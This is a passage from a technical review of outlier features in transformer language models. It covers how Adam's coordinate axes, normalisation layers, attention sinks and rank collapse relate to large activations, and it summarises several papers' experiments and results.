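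A poor choice of axes also slows learning. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with Adam, rotating the gradients before each update and rotating the steps back afterwards. A random rotation across all the weights slowed training by 16%, and by 96% in a small vision transformer. It hardly affected a ResNet, an older type of image network that gains less from Adam.

In the two-weight example with the original axes, Adam scales up the step for the weight with the small gradient. After the rotation, the large gradient dominates both axes, so Adam no longer moves the small-gradient weight. Maes and colleagues found the same kind of change in GPT-2, where a random global rotation made the average squared gradients more alike, so Adam's step sizes varied less between directions.

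The damage depended on how widely the rotation mixed the weights. Separate rotations within each layer did less harm than a global one. Rotations that mixed only the weights feeding the same output neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 learned slightly faster with them.

This may explain why OrthoAdam performed only slightly worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 26.8 compared with 26.6. OrthoAdam uses a separate rotation for each parameter array, so it doesn't mix weights from different layers. The small gap is also compatible with slightly slower learning, since a short delay may barely change the perplexity at the end of a run.

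Rotations learned from the gradients can avoid the slowdown. Maes and colleagues computed the singular directions of each layer's gradient every 200 steps and ran Adam along them. GPT-2 learned faster this way than with the standard axes or random ones, probably because the new axes separate strong gradient directions from weak ones, so Adam can still give them different step sizes. But the distribution of average squared gradients didn't clearly explain the improvement, so Maes and colleagues think the relationship between the axes and Adam's speed is more complicated. SOAP chooses its axes in a similar way. It also learned faster per step than Adam, and it produced much smaller outliers.

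## Are normalisation layers to blame?

Normalisation layers contribute to outlier features, but probably not through their learned scales, which researchers suspected first. When He and colleagues removed the layers that act on the residual stream and kept training stable in other ways, kurtosis fell sharply and perplexity hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about whether outliers do something useful in networks that keep these layers.

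### The learned scale

Kovaleva and colleagues attributed BERT's outliers to LayerNorm's learned scale γ and bias β, which both have high values at the same coordinates throughout the network. The size of these weights alone didn't explain the outliers' importance. Zeroing the 24 scale and bias pairs at the two outlier coordinates raised BERT's loss to 4.53, while zeroing the 24 pairs with the largest scales raised it only to 2.74.

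*Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described LayerNorm's scaling parameter, γ, as an amplifier of outliers. In a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, both γ and LayerNorm's output were unusually large at coordinate 308. Dividing γ out of the output reduced the distortion caused by rounding. After six-bit rounding, the cosine similarity between the rounded and original outputs was 93.3–98.6% across the twelve layers with γ, and 98.7–99.4% without it. But the same coordinates already stood out before being multiplied by γ, so γ enlarged these outliers but did not necessarily create them.

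BERT is also a Post-Norm model, so γ multiplies the residual stream in every layer. In a Pre-Norm model, γ multiplies only the copy of the stream that enters each sub-block, so it can't enlarge the stream directly. Kovaleva and colleagues nevertheless found that GPT-2, a Pre-Norm model, depends similarly on a few coordinates. Disabling six of them raised the model's perplexity more than 300-fold.

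Elhage et al. still found outliers after replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had one learned scale for the whole vector, and concluded that LayerNorm was not the cause. He et al. compared LayerNorm and RMSNorm with a version that had no learned parameters. Kurtosis became large in all of their 130-million-parameter Pre-Norm models and was highest in the version without learned parameters. Post-Norm models also developed outliers.

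He and colleagues therefore agreed that outliers don't need learned scales, but they rejected the conclusion that normalisation doesn't help cause them. All of these variants still divide each token's vector by its overall size, so none tests what happens without that division.

The two positions can be reconciled. Elhage and colleagues asked why large values line up with individual coordinates. An RMSNorm with a single scale treats every direction alike, so it can't cause this alignment. It could still lead the network to build a large shared vector, which Adam then concentrates in a few coordinates. This would explain why He and colleagues found much lower kurtosis with SOAP, even in models with normalisation.

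### The Outlier Protected block

Simply deleting the normalisation layers would make for an unfair comparison, because transformers without them often train slowly or fail. He and colleagues identified two benefits of normalisation and designed the Outlier Protected block to provide both in other ways. It changes a Pre-Norm block in four steps:

1. Remove the normalisation layers at the inputs to attention and the feed-forward layers.
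2. Multiply each sub-block's output by a number β below 1, roughly in proportion to 1/√depth.
3. Normalise the queries and keys inside each attention head.
4. Optionally, multiply the feed-forward input by a constant α, to keep the inputs to the activation function at a suitable size.

With MHA for multi-head attention and MLP for the feed-forward layers, the block computes

$$\hat X=X+\beta_1\,\mathrm{MHA}(X),\qquad X'=\hat X+\beta_2\,\mathrm{MLP}(\alpha\hat X)$$

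and each attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(XW_Q)\,\mathrm{Norm}(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\Big)XW_V$$

where M is the causal mask and d_k is the number of coordinates in each query and key.

The second step reproduces a side effect of Pre-Norm, which makes each new contribution small relative to the growing residual stream. He and colleagues fixed β at 0.3 in their six-layer models, but in a 24-layer model they started it at 0.1 and let it vary.

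The third step prevents entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only one or a few others. Without normalisation, queries and keys both grow in proportion to the stream, so doubling the stream quadruples the attention scores. If RMSNorm without a learned scale normalises the queries and keys, each has length √d_k, and no score can exceed √d_k, which is 8 for a head with 64 coordinates.

This step was necessary for good performance. In 320-million-parameter models, the unnormalised design with scaled branches but no control on attention reached a perplexity of 16.6, compared with 16.2 for the full block. The run that reached 16.6 succeeded only with a more stable way of computing the softmax. At a lower learning rate, perplexity was 17.4.

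The Outlier Protected block normalises only the queries and keys. It does not divide the residual stream, or the input to the value weights or feed-forward layers, by a token's overall size. He et al. also removed the usual normalisation layer before the unembedding.

### Results from 100 million to 7 billion parameters

The first comparisons used Languini Books. The two smaller sizes trained on about 3.3 billion tokens and the largest on 4.2 billion.

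| Parameters | Perplexity, Pre-Norm | Perplexity, Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320 million | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

At the largest size, peak kurtosis was higher with Pre-Norm in every layer, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, but the vectors entering the unembedding had similar kurtosis in both designs. He and colleagues take this as a sign that some outliers reflect the task, since a model has to arrange these vectors to make its predictions.

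They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model of each kind on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The Outlier Protected model closely matched the Pre-Norm model's loss, and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout training. These longer runs are a useful check because outliers could have appeared after the point where the shorter runs ended.

In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the Pre-Norm model's kurtosis, averaged over layers, exceeded 600, while the Outlier Protected model's peaked below 10. Their losses were again about the same. These models trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the result mostly concerns early training. The comparison should have favoured Pre-Norm, though, because He and colleagues used settings tuned for it.

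The two designs matched in perplexity, but adding query and key normalisation to the 320-million-parameter Pre-Norm model improved its perplexity from 16.2 to 16.0, slightly better than the Outlier Protected model, which already has this feature. Removing the other normalisation layers may therefore worsen perplexity slightly, though the difference is only 0.2 and comes from a single comparison.

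### Which of the changes lowers kurtosis?

He and colleagues also moved from Pre-Norm to the new block in stages, using 130-million-parameter models trained on code. The table shows which parts each model normalised. "Q/K input" means the stream before the query and key weights, and "Q/K output" means the queries and keys. Every model except the first had scaled branches. The last two columns give peak values at the input to the second block, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation for kurtosis.

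| Model | Feed-forward input | Value input | Q/K input | Q/K output | Token correlation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-Norm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.72 | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| Scaled branches | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.47 | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| All norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Attention norms only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.29 | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| Values and Q/K output | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.27 | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
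| Q/K input and output | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| Q/K input only | No | No | Yes | No | 0.37 | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| Outlier Protected | No | No | No | Yes | 0.17 | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Kurtosis fell from 132 to 12.7 even in the model that kept all its original normalisation layers. Scaling the branches and normalising the queries and keys therefore reduced it about tenfold, and removing the layers reduced it a further threefold. This counts against the simplest reading of the scaling runs, that the whole improvement comes from removing normalisation.

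Normalising the queries and keys has the clearest effect. In the model that otherwise normalised only the query and key input, it reduced kurtosis from 64 to 2.5 and token correlation from 0.37 to 0.15. Token correlation may fall because normalisation keeps the attention scores small, which makes it harder for all tokens to concentrate their attention on the same token. If every token gave all its attention to the first, for example, they would all receive the first token's value vector and become more alike.

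The effect of removing the other normalisation layers depends on their position. Removing normalisation from the feed-forward input barely changed kurtosis, which went from 12.7 to 11.8. Removing it from the value input lowered kurtosis in both available comparisons, from 11.8 to 2.5 and from 6.4 to 4.3. Each difference is only slightly larger than the larger standard deviation of the two models compared, so with three seeds per model this is weak evidence.

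### Restoring the final LayerNorm

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues isolated normalisation more cleanly by restoring only the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding, to the 1.2-billion-parameter Outlier Protected design. Kurtosis and token correlation rose in the last few blocks before that layer, while earlier blocks hardly changed. Perplexity was 0.1 worse.

The increase was smaller than the outliers in a full Pre-Norm model. The final LayerNorm comes after the blocks that changed, so it can't have altered their activations directly and must have changed what those blocks learned to produce. Normalisation can therefore encourage outliers in the unnormalised stream that feeds it.

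Further evidence comes from the feed-forward image classifier, which has no queries or keys to complicate the comparison. Its kurtosis was higher with normalisation layers than without them, under both Adam and gradient descent.

### Does it matter whether a sub-block preserves scale?

He and colleagues suggest that the important property is homogeneity. A sub-block f is homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive number k multiplies its output by the same number:

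$$f(kx)=k\,f(x)$$

Feed-forward layers with ReLU and no biases satisfy f(kx) = kf(x) for k > 0. Attention with normalised queries and keys does too, because scaling the stream scales the values but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Putting a normalisation layer before the values or the feed-forward layers breaks this property, because f(kx) then equals f(x) and the sub-block's output no longer depends on the overall size of the stream.

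The two models with the lowest kurtosis, 2.5 and 4.3, were homogeneous, at least at the start of training. The model with the next lowest, 6.4, was not homogeneous because it normalised the value input. Its kurtosis and token correlation rose steeply at first, peaked within 10,000 steps and then fell, a pattern He and colleagues often saw with Pre-Norm.

But the model that normalised only the query and key input was also homogeneous, and its kurtosis averaged 64, so homogeneity isn't enough to prevent outliers. Exact homogeneity doesn't seem necessary either, because the 1.2- and 7-billion-parameter Outlier Protected models used GELU, which is not homogeneous, and still had low kurtosis. He and colleagues also do not explain why ignoring the scale of the stream would make individual coordinates grow.

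### Outliers as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a network uses outlier features, which they call residual sinks, together with RMSNorm to control the size of all the other features.

Suppose a token has 1,024 coordinates, each of size 1. RMSNorm leaves them at 1. If one coordinate grows to 100, the root mean square rises to 3.28, and RMSNorm shrinks the other 1,023 coordinates to 0.30. The large coordinate comes out at 30, but the learned scale γ can reduce it. With a γ of 0.004 at that coordinate, it ends up at 0.12, so the outlier shrinks the other coordinates while contributing almost nothing itself.

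Qiu and colleagues also prove a general limit. Let r be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and let ε be its γ divided by the largest γ. The root-mean-square size of the output is then at most

$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

When ε is small, this limit falls as the outlier grows. In the example, r is about 0.95 and the limit is about 0.30.

Trained models have the small scales that this account requires. In a 24-billion-parameter model, most entries of γ were close to 1, but at the outlier coordinate, 304, γ fell as low as 0.004. Wei and colleagues saw the opposite in BERT, where γ was large at the outlier coordinates. The placement of the normalisation layers could explain the difference. In Post-Norm BERT, a large γ creates the large coordinate that the next LayerNorm receives, whereas in a Pre-Norm model, γ acts only after the outlier has shrunk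 the other coordinates.

Outlier features can emerge without small learned scales, since He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis in models with no learned scales. In those models, the weight matrix after the normalisation layer could learn to ignore the outlier coordinate.

The account also covers coordinates that are large on nearly every token, not just massive activations on a few. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has learned parameters that take over the role of attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it, but it still had such coordinates.

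### What happens when a model cannot use outliers?

Qiu and colleagues tested their account by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. They first tried to suppress outliers in two ways. One was to cap values in the residual stream. The other was to replace normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, which applies

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

to each coordinate separately. A large coordinate can't shrink the others under DyT, so it can't act as a volume control.

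They also tried three ways of giving the model another means of rescaling: gated attention, PreAffine and GatedNorm. PreAffine multiplies the stream by a learned vector p before normalising it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(p\odot x)$$

The model can then store the large value in p instead of in the activations. GatedNorm applies a gate to the output y of RMSNorm:

$$y'=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{swish}(W_1y)\big)\odot y$$

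Here swish is a smooth activation function, and W₁ and W₂ are narrow weight matrices that add only 3.7 million parameters. The sigmoid gives each coordinate a multiplier between 0 and 1, so the model can scale coordinates down without needing an outlier.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values capped at 100 or 10 | – | Diverged |
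| DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention and gated DyT | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The results support this account. Suppressing outliers without providing another way to rescale made the loss worse or stopped training, while providing one reduced both the outliers and the loss. Adding gates also recovered most of the performance that DyT had lost.

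An experiment with the feed-forward activation function supports the same conclusion. Replacing swish with a sigmoid, which limits how large the outputs can grow, raised the standard model's loss from 1.964 to 1.975. In models with gated attention and GatedNorm, the same change lowered the loss slightly, from 1.951 to 1.948.

PreAffine is the most direct evidence because it shows where the large value went. In the 24-billion-parameter model, it cut the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, while one entry of p grew to 7.19 and γ at the same coordinate fell to 0.06. The model had learned to enlarge a coordinate just before normalisation and shrink it just after, as a volume control would require.

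GatedNorm also raised the average benchmark score of larger models, from 41.7 to 43.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and from 52.7 to 54.8 in the 24-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion. These gains probably came from being able to adjust coordinates individually. A simpler gate, with one multiplier for the whole vector, is a closer substitute for an outlier, and it reduced outliers about as well but performed only about as well as the baseline. GatedNorm's gains therefore don't show that outliers had been controlling the vector's overall scale.

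The capping experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. With gated attention, capping every value at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, and each setting has just one result. The cap also limits a coordinate's absolute size but not its size relative to the others. If ordinary coordinates are around 0.1, a coordinate capped at 10 is still 100 times larger and can shrink the others through normalisation.

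### How far do the two accounts conflict?

He et al. and Qiu et al. agree that outliers shrink when the stream isn't normalised. The volume-control account may explain the homogeneity result, since a large coordinate can't scale down the others in a block that doesn't divide by the token's size. The two papers report different effects on performance, though. The Outlier Protected block matched Pre-Norm's performance, whereas DyT raised the loss by 0.25.

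Some of that gap may come from the learning rate. DyT without gates diverged at 0.001 and trained successfully only at 0.0005, but Qiu and colleagues compared it with a standard model trained at 0.0043. A standard model trained at 0.0005 might also have had a higher loss.

Sun and colleagues compared DyT with Pre-Norm in their 7-billion-parameter models, at a learning rate of 0.0003. DyT reached a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 for Pre-Norm, and lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 153. This is strong evidence against the claim that replacing normalisation always hurts performance, but normalisation may still allow higher learning rates.

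DyT also lacks some of the Outlier Protected block's safeguards. It limits the size of each coordinate but doesn't scale down the branches. He et al.'s own model without query and key normalisation was also unstable at a high learning rate, so removing normalisation can harm training for reasons unrelated to outliers. Gated attention let DyT train at higher learning rates, which suggests that attention caused much of the instability.

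The Outlier Protected block may also have its own way of controlling scale. An outlier feature with nearly the same value on every token scales down the other coordinates by nearly the same factor each time. A constant β can have much the same effect by scaling the sub-block's output.

In the 1,024-coordinate example without an outlier, doubling every coordinate from 1 to 2 leaves RMSNorm's output at 1. With one coordinate fixed at 100, doubling the others raises their outputs from 0.30 to 0.54. A large constant coordinate therefore makes RMSNorm behave more like a fixed multiplier, which lets the sub-block respond to the size of the rest of the vector. In this respect, a Pre-Norm network with outliers resembles an Outlier Protected network without them. This effect follows from the RMSNorm formula, but whether trained networks benefit from it is an open question.

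On this reading, outliers can be useful in a Pre-Norm network without being necessary for transformers in general. The title of Qiu and colleagues' paper calls outlier-driven rescaling essential, but their best models had much smaller outliers than the standard one. Their results support the narrower claim that removing outliers is harmful if the network has no other way to rescale its activations. They say they do not know why training needs this rescaling.

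A model with matched perplexity may still be worse in other ways. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) studied BERT models with a modified softmax that reduces outliers. BERT-base's perplexity improved from 4.71 to 4.51, but its average score after fine-tuning on a set of language tasks fell from 81.7 to 68.1. The modified softmax depended on sequence length, and correcting this raised the score to 73.8, so at least part of the drop came from the method rather than the absence of outliers. The result is still a reason to fine-tune Outlier Protected models before concluding that they perform as well as standard ones.

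A direct test would be to train Pre-Norm, DyT and Outlier Protected models on the same data, each at its own best learning rate and all with scaled branches and normalised queries and keys. If DyT then matched the others, the lack of these protections would explain its earlier poor results. If it still did worse, the volume-control account would be more convincing.

Adding a single-multiplier gate to the Outlier Protected block would test whether the block lacks a useful way to rescale individual tokens. The experiment would need to measure kurtosis and token correlation as well as the largest activation. Qiu and colleagues reported only the largest activation when comparing their 2-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show whether gates reduce outliers by keeping tokens distinct or by making large coordinates unnecessary.

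## Does lost rank cause the outliers, or do outliers cause the lost rank?

A massive activation lowers a layer's effective rank by itself, and trained models show this effect clearly. The direction of causation is less clear for outlier features. Similar token representations seem to help them grow under Adam, but tokens can also become similar without them, and no experiment has established which comes first. Most of the published evidence concerns the layer where changes first appear rather than the training step.

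### Why measuring both is not enough

An uncentred matrix with very high kurtosis must have a low participation ratio, so finding the two together doesn't show which caused the other. One large column or one large row is enough to make a matrix nearly rank one. Matrices A and B, the earlier examples with four tokens and four coordinates, illustrate both cases. The third coordinate is near 9 on every token in A, while in B it is 900 on the first token and small on the rest. The table gives their participation ratios after different treatments.

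| Treatment | Matrix A | Matrix B | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Subtract the average token | 2.08 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Drop the first token | 1.01 | 1.59 | 3 |
| Scale all tokens to the same length | 1.01 | 2.20 | 4 |

Subtracting the average token removes most of the large column in A. It doesn't help with B, where the average token's third coordinate is about 225, far from the third coordinate of every row. Dropping the first token or scaling the tokens reveals the variety in B but not in A.

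None of these treatments shows whether A has an outlier feature, because rotating A's coordinates could spread the large column over all four without changing any of A's values in the table. The large column also makes A's tokens similar. Without it, their average cosine falls from 0.99 to −0.15. An outlier feature can therefore cause a high token correlation rather than result from it.

The measured rank depends just as much on the method in real models. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 coordinates, on about 31,000 token positions. In layer 14 of 28, one direction carried 99.5% of the variance. Even after centring, the entropy formula applied to eigenvalues gave an effective rank of 1.06. Scaling the token vectors to the same length raised it to 309. Applying the formula to singular values instead gave about 120 for the unscaled layer,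 with or without centring. A report that a middle layer has collapsed to rank one may therefore reflect only a few very large token vectors.

### Massive activations and compression valleys

In many language models, the entropy of the activation matrix drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern called a compression valley. This entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, usually computed without centring. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one token with very large activations is enough to produce a valley.

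Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the total squared length of the others. Projecting every token onto the first token's direction gives a lower bound on the largest singular value:

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

Here α is the average squared cosine between the first token and each other token, weighted by the other token's squared length. The top direction therefore accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total squared activation.

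Suppose the first token is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others and orthogonal to all of them. Then M is 10 times R, α is 0, and the top direction holds at least about 91% of the total. The participation ratio is at most 1.21, even if the other 1,000 tokens are orthogonal to one another.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that αR was small compared with M throughout the valleys they examined, so the valleys came mainly from the first token's large norm. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in that norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In Gemma 7B, the first token's norm was already large at the start, and the valley formed instead because the other tokens' norms shrank.

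Deleting the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B removed the massive activation. Entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations formed in more than one stage, and removing any single stage only partly reversed the compression.

This is good evidence that massive activations cause the low entropy in a finished model. The paper is less clear about how varied the tokens are without them, because it describes the entropy both as normalised and in bits. If 0.5 means half the maximum, the tokens vary a lot. If it means half a bit, the activations still have only about 1.4 effective directions, and low rank has a second cause that the massive activation had masked.

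Some measurements show no valley. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports near-zero normalised entropy in the middle layers of a standard model, but no collapse in a design whose width changes between layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank rises through the early layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and then stays fairly steady. The Qwen3 figures show that such a disagreement could come from the formula or the treatment of large tokens rather than a real difference between the models.

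### How massive activations form across layers

A massive activation can appear within a single layer. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tokens in Qwen3-4B had similar sizes until layer 7, where the first token grew several hundredfold. RMSNorm's learned scales amplified this token more than the others, and the feed-forward layer amplified it much further. The residual stream then carried the large value through the later layers.

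After layer 7, the first token's direction hardly changed between layers or between texts. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the inputs to attention less diverse. Their result supports the view that outliers come before the lost rank, but it concerns how similar first tokens are across texts, and tokens within one text could remain distinct.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process one step further back, to the averaging in attention. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over several value vectors. If those vectors were independent and attention were uniform, the hundredth token's average would have a hundredth of the first token's variance. This difference in variance makes the first token stand out before any massive activation exists.

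In Llama-2-7B, this difference activated a feed-forward neuron that wrote mainly to a few coordinates. At the input to the next attention sub-block, the first token's largest coordinate was 263 times the average size of its coordinates. To test the explanation, Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new attention sink. Increasing the token's variance around the average had the same effect, but lengthening its vector did not.

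They also trained 152-million-parameter models from scratch. In the standard model, the effective rank (by Roy and Vetterli's formula) dropped in the early layers as a few coordinates came to dominate the first token. Dominance is the first token's largest coordinate divided by the average size of its coordinates. Normalising the output of each attention head reduced dominance and raised the effective rank. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

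| Model | Effective rank | Dominance | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 344 | 83 | 2.781 |
| Normalised heads | 446 | 34 | 2.742 |

These results suggest that averaging leads to massive activations, which then lower the effective rank. The effect on rank is less certain, because the added normalisation changed every token's attention output, not just the first token's. The rank could have risen partly because the other tokens became more varied.

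### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

The order in which outliers and lost rank appear across layers doesn't explain why training produced them. In a forward pass, layer 2 affects layer 20 and not the reverse, but during training the gradients that shape layer 2 pass back through layer 20. A network could therefore learn to create an outlier in an early layer because it prevents a problem in a later one.

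*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks prevent too much mixing between tokens. The first token's value vector is often very short, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the residual stream, and the other tokens keep their differences.

The researchers changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further to other tokens when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. But removing a token that a model depends on can also cause other damage. In a small model that they had always trained with this token first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

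Their training runs avoid this problem. They trained models with roughly 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the sequence length. Longer sequences give attention more tokens to mix. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although the models reached similar losses.

Sinks were also more common in larger models. In LLaMA 3.1, the share of heads that put at least 80% of their attention on the first token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. This fits the argument, since deeper networks mix tokens more times, but the models also differ in width and number of heads.

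Barbero and colleagues also found that Gemma's tokens were further from their average when the prompt included the start token. A massive activation in one token increases this distance but lowers effective rank, so it can make the same layer look well spread by one measure and collapsed by the other. In matrix B, the total distance from the average is 779 with the first token and 1.04 without it.

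*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that mixing makes tokens alike in a trained model. It reports that cutting the rank of GPT-2's attention weights to an eighth made attention more diffuse. At layer 8, the average cosine similarity between tokens rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and effective rank fell from 4.21 to 3.55. The same cut raised effective rank in an untrained model, so the trained model's drop probably came from losing the selective attention patterns it had learned. The experiment shows that mixing can lower rank, but not that this produces outliers.

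Attention sinks can also form without massive activations, as they did in models trained with Park and colleagues' architectural changes and the Muon optimizer. In a related experiment described by McClendon and colleagues, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients passing through attention's value vectors. This shrank the massive activations, but the sinks remained.

Chen and colleagues argue that a token that receives attention from many others also accumulates their gradients. Normalisation divides the gradient by the token's size, so a larger token receives a smaller gradient. When McClendon and colleagues removed individual large coordinates from a trained model, the gradient changed with the size of the whole token, not with any one coordinate, as this rule predicts.

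Together, these studies suggest that the need to limit mixing encourages attention sinks, which then encourage massive activations. If so, massive activations lower the network's matrix entropy even while it keeps its other tokens distinct. Outlier features may not form for the same reason, since they are large on most tokens rather than just the sink.

### Effective rank over training

Checkpoints can show which appears first during training, if they are close enough together. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, sinks and low entropy had all appeared in Pythia by about step 1,000. But their previous checkpoint was step 1, so any of the three could have come first. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) places a boundary between two phases of Pythia-1.4B's training at steps 256–512, between those two checkpoints.

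Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed effective rank through the training of OLMo and Pythia models. They took the last token of each text, so a massive activation on the first token could not dominate the matrix. They found the same three phases in both families:

1. While the learning rate was rising, effective rank fell quickly and the models produced repetitive text.
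2. It then grew two- to threefold, as the models learned which short sequences of words were common.
3. Later it fell again, while the models got better at using longer contexts.

The larger OLMo 2 model went through further rises and falls late in training. Intermediate layers showed the same pattern as the last layer.

The initial fall in effective rank matches the early rise in token similarity in Pythia, and that rise probably came before most outliers. This supports the view that lost rank comes first. But effective rank then recovered, so an early collapse could cause later outliers only by leaving a lasting change in the weights.

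The later fall in effective rank probably didn't start the outliers, because many had already formed. In Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues found that the largest coordinates of the key token had mostly reached their greatest distance above the median by step 10,000. The gap between these coordinates and the next largest kept widening until step 143,000. Outliers and effective rank may therefore influence each other late in training, but these measurements come from different tokens and can't show which leads.

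A third factor could also cause both lost rank and outliers. In simplified models, Li and colleagues reproduced the phases using only uneven word frequencies, the usual training loss and fewer coordinates than vocabulary items, so their explanation does not require outliers.

The weaker directions can also matter when effective rank is low. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B's last layer, accuracy on a science test fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. A model can also have a high effective rank and perform poorly. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples, and its effective rank nearly doubled while its loss on other text rose by 75%.

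### A collapse that training did not undo

Rather than only observing checkpoints, Hofmann and Mäder weakened the skip connections in trained models to lower their rank. Further training did not restore it, since almost no gradient reached the query and key weights. They also added loss terms that rewarded higher rank or less similar tokens, but none repaired the models, even when the added gradient was about a tenth the size of the ordinary one.

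The collapse began when the skip connections were at 2–3% of their normal strength, but reversing it usually took much stronger connections. When the researchers raised the strength directly to 10%, only 2 of 8 models in the main study recovered, compared with 7 of 8 at 30% and all 8 at 60%. Models that stayed collapsed for longer before the switch to 30% recovered more slowly or not at all. Lost rank can therefore maintain itself once it becomes severe enough.

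This is strong evidence that lost rank can stop a model from learning, but it doesn't show that lost rank creates outliers, because the study did not track kurtosis. That could be tested easily by measuring kurtosis in the saved models. Hofmann and Mäder trained them with AdamW, so if similar tokens are enough to cause outlier features under a diagonal optimiser, kurtosis should have risen after the skip connections weakened. If it stayed low, the token-similarity explanation would need a further condition, such as attention weights that can still learn.

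Runs that fail on their own are harder to interpret. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) points out that exploding activations are usually dominated by one direction, so low rank in such a run isn't independent evidence that collapse came before the failure.

### The rank of weight matrices

Some studies of lost rank concern weights rather than activations. The two can affect each other. For a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the gradient is

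$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=X^\top G$$

where G is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The rank of the gradient can't exceed the rank of X. If the activations have only five directions, a step of gradient descent can change W in at most five directions. Adam's separate step sizes can raise the rank of the update, and a trace of noise gives X full rank, so this limit is looser in practice.

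In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for attention and use it to explain why training sometimes fails. Like Hofmann and Mäder, they measured stable rank, but for weight matrices. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the early layers' weights fell sharply around step 20,000, before the gradients exploded.

When the overall size of a weight matrix is fixed, a lower stable rank means a larger top singular value, so the matrix can stretch some inputs more. Neighbouring layers also became better aligned, so that one layer's strongest output direction was the next layer's strongest input direction. If each of L layers can stretch its input by at least M and the alignment is at least a, the whole network can stretch an input by at least

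$$\frac{(aM)^L}{a}$$

With 24 layers and aM = 1.2, this is at least 79.

Every 100 steps, MSign interrupts this process by making all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix equal while keeping the matrix's overall magnitude. It prevented failure in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, all of which failed with ordinary AdamW. In the two smallest models, applying it to the attention weights alone prevented failure, but applying it to the feed-forward weights alone did not.

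This intervention is good evidence that low weight rank contributes to exploding gradients. It doesn't show whether outlier features appear before or after the loss of rank, because Ren and colleagues tracked weight rank and gradient size, not kurtosis. Measuring kurtosis with and without MSign would show whether restoring weight rank also prevents outliers.

The rank of the unembedding matrix seems to depend mostly on training settings, such as batch size and weight decay. Small batches lower the rank, and Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this is because common words dominate the gradients and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions.

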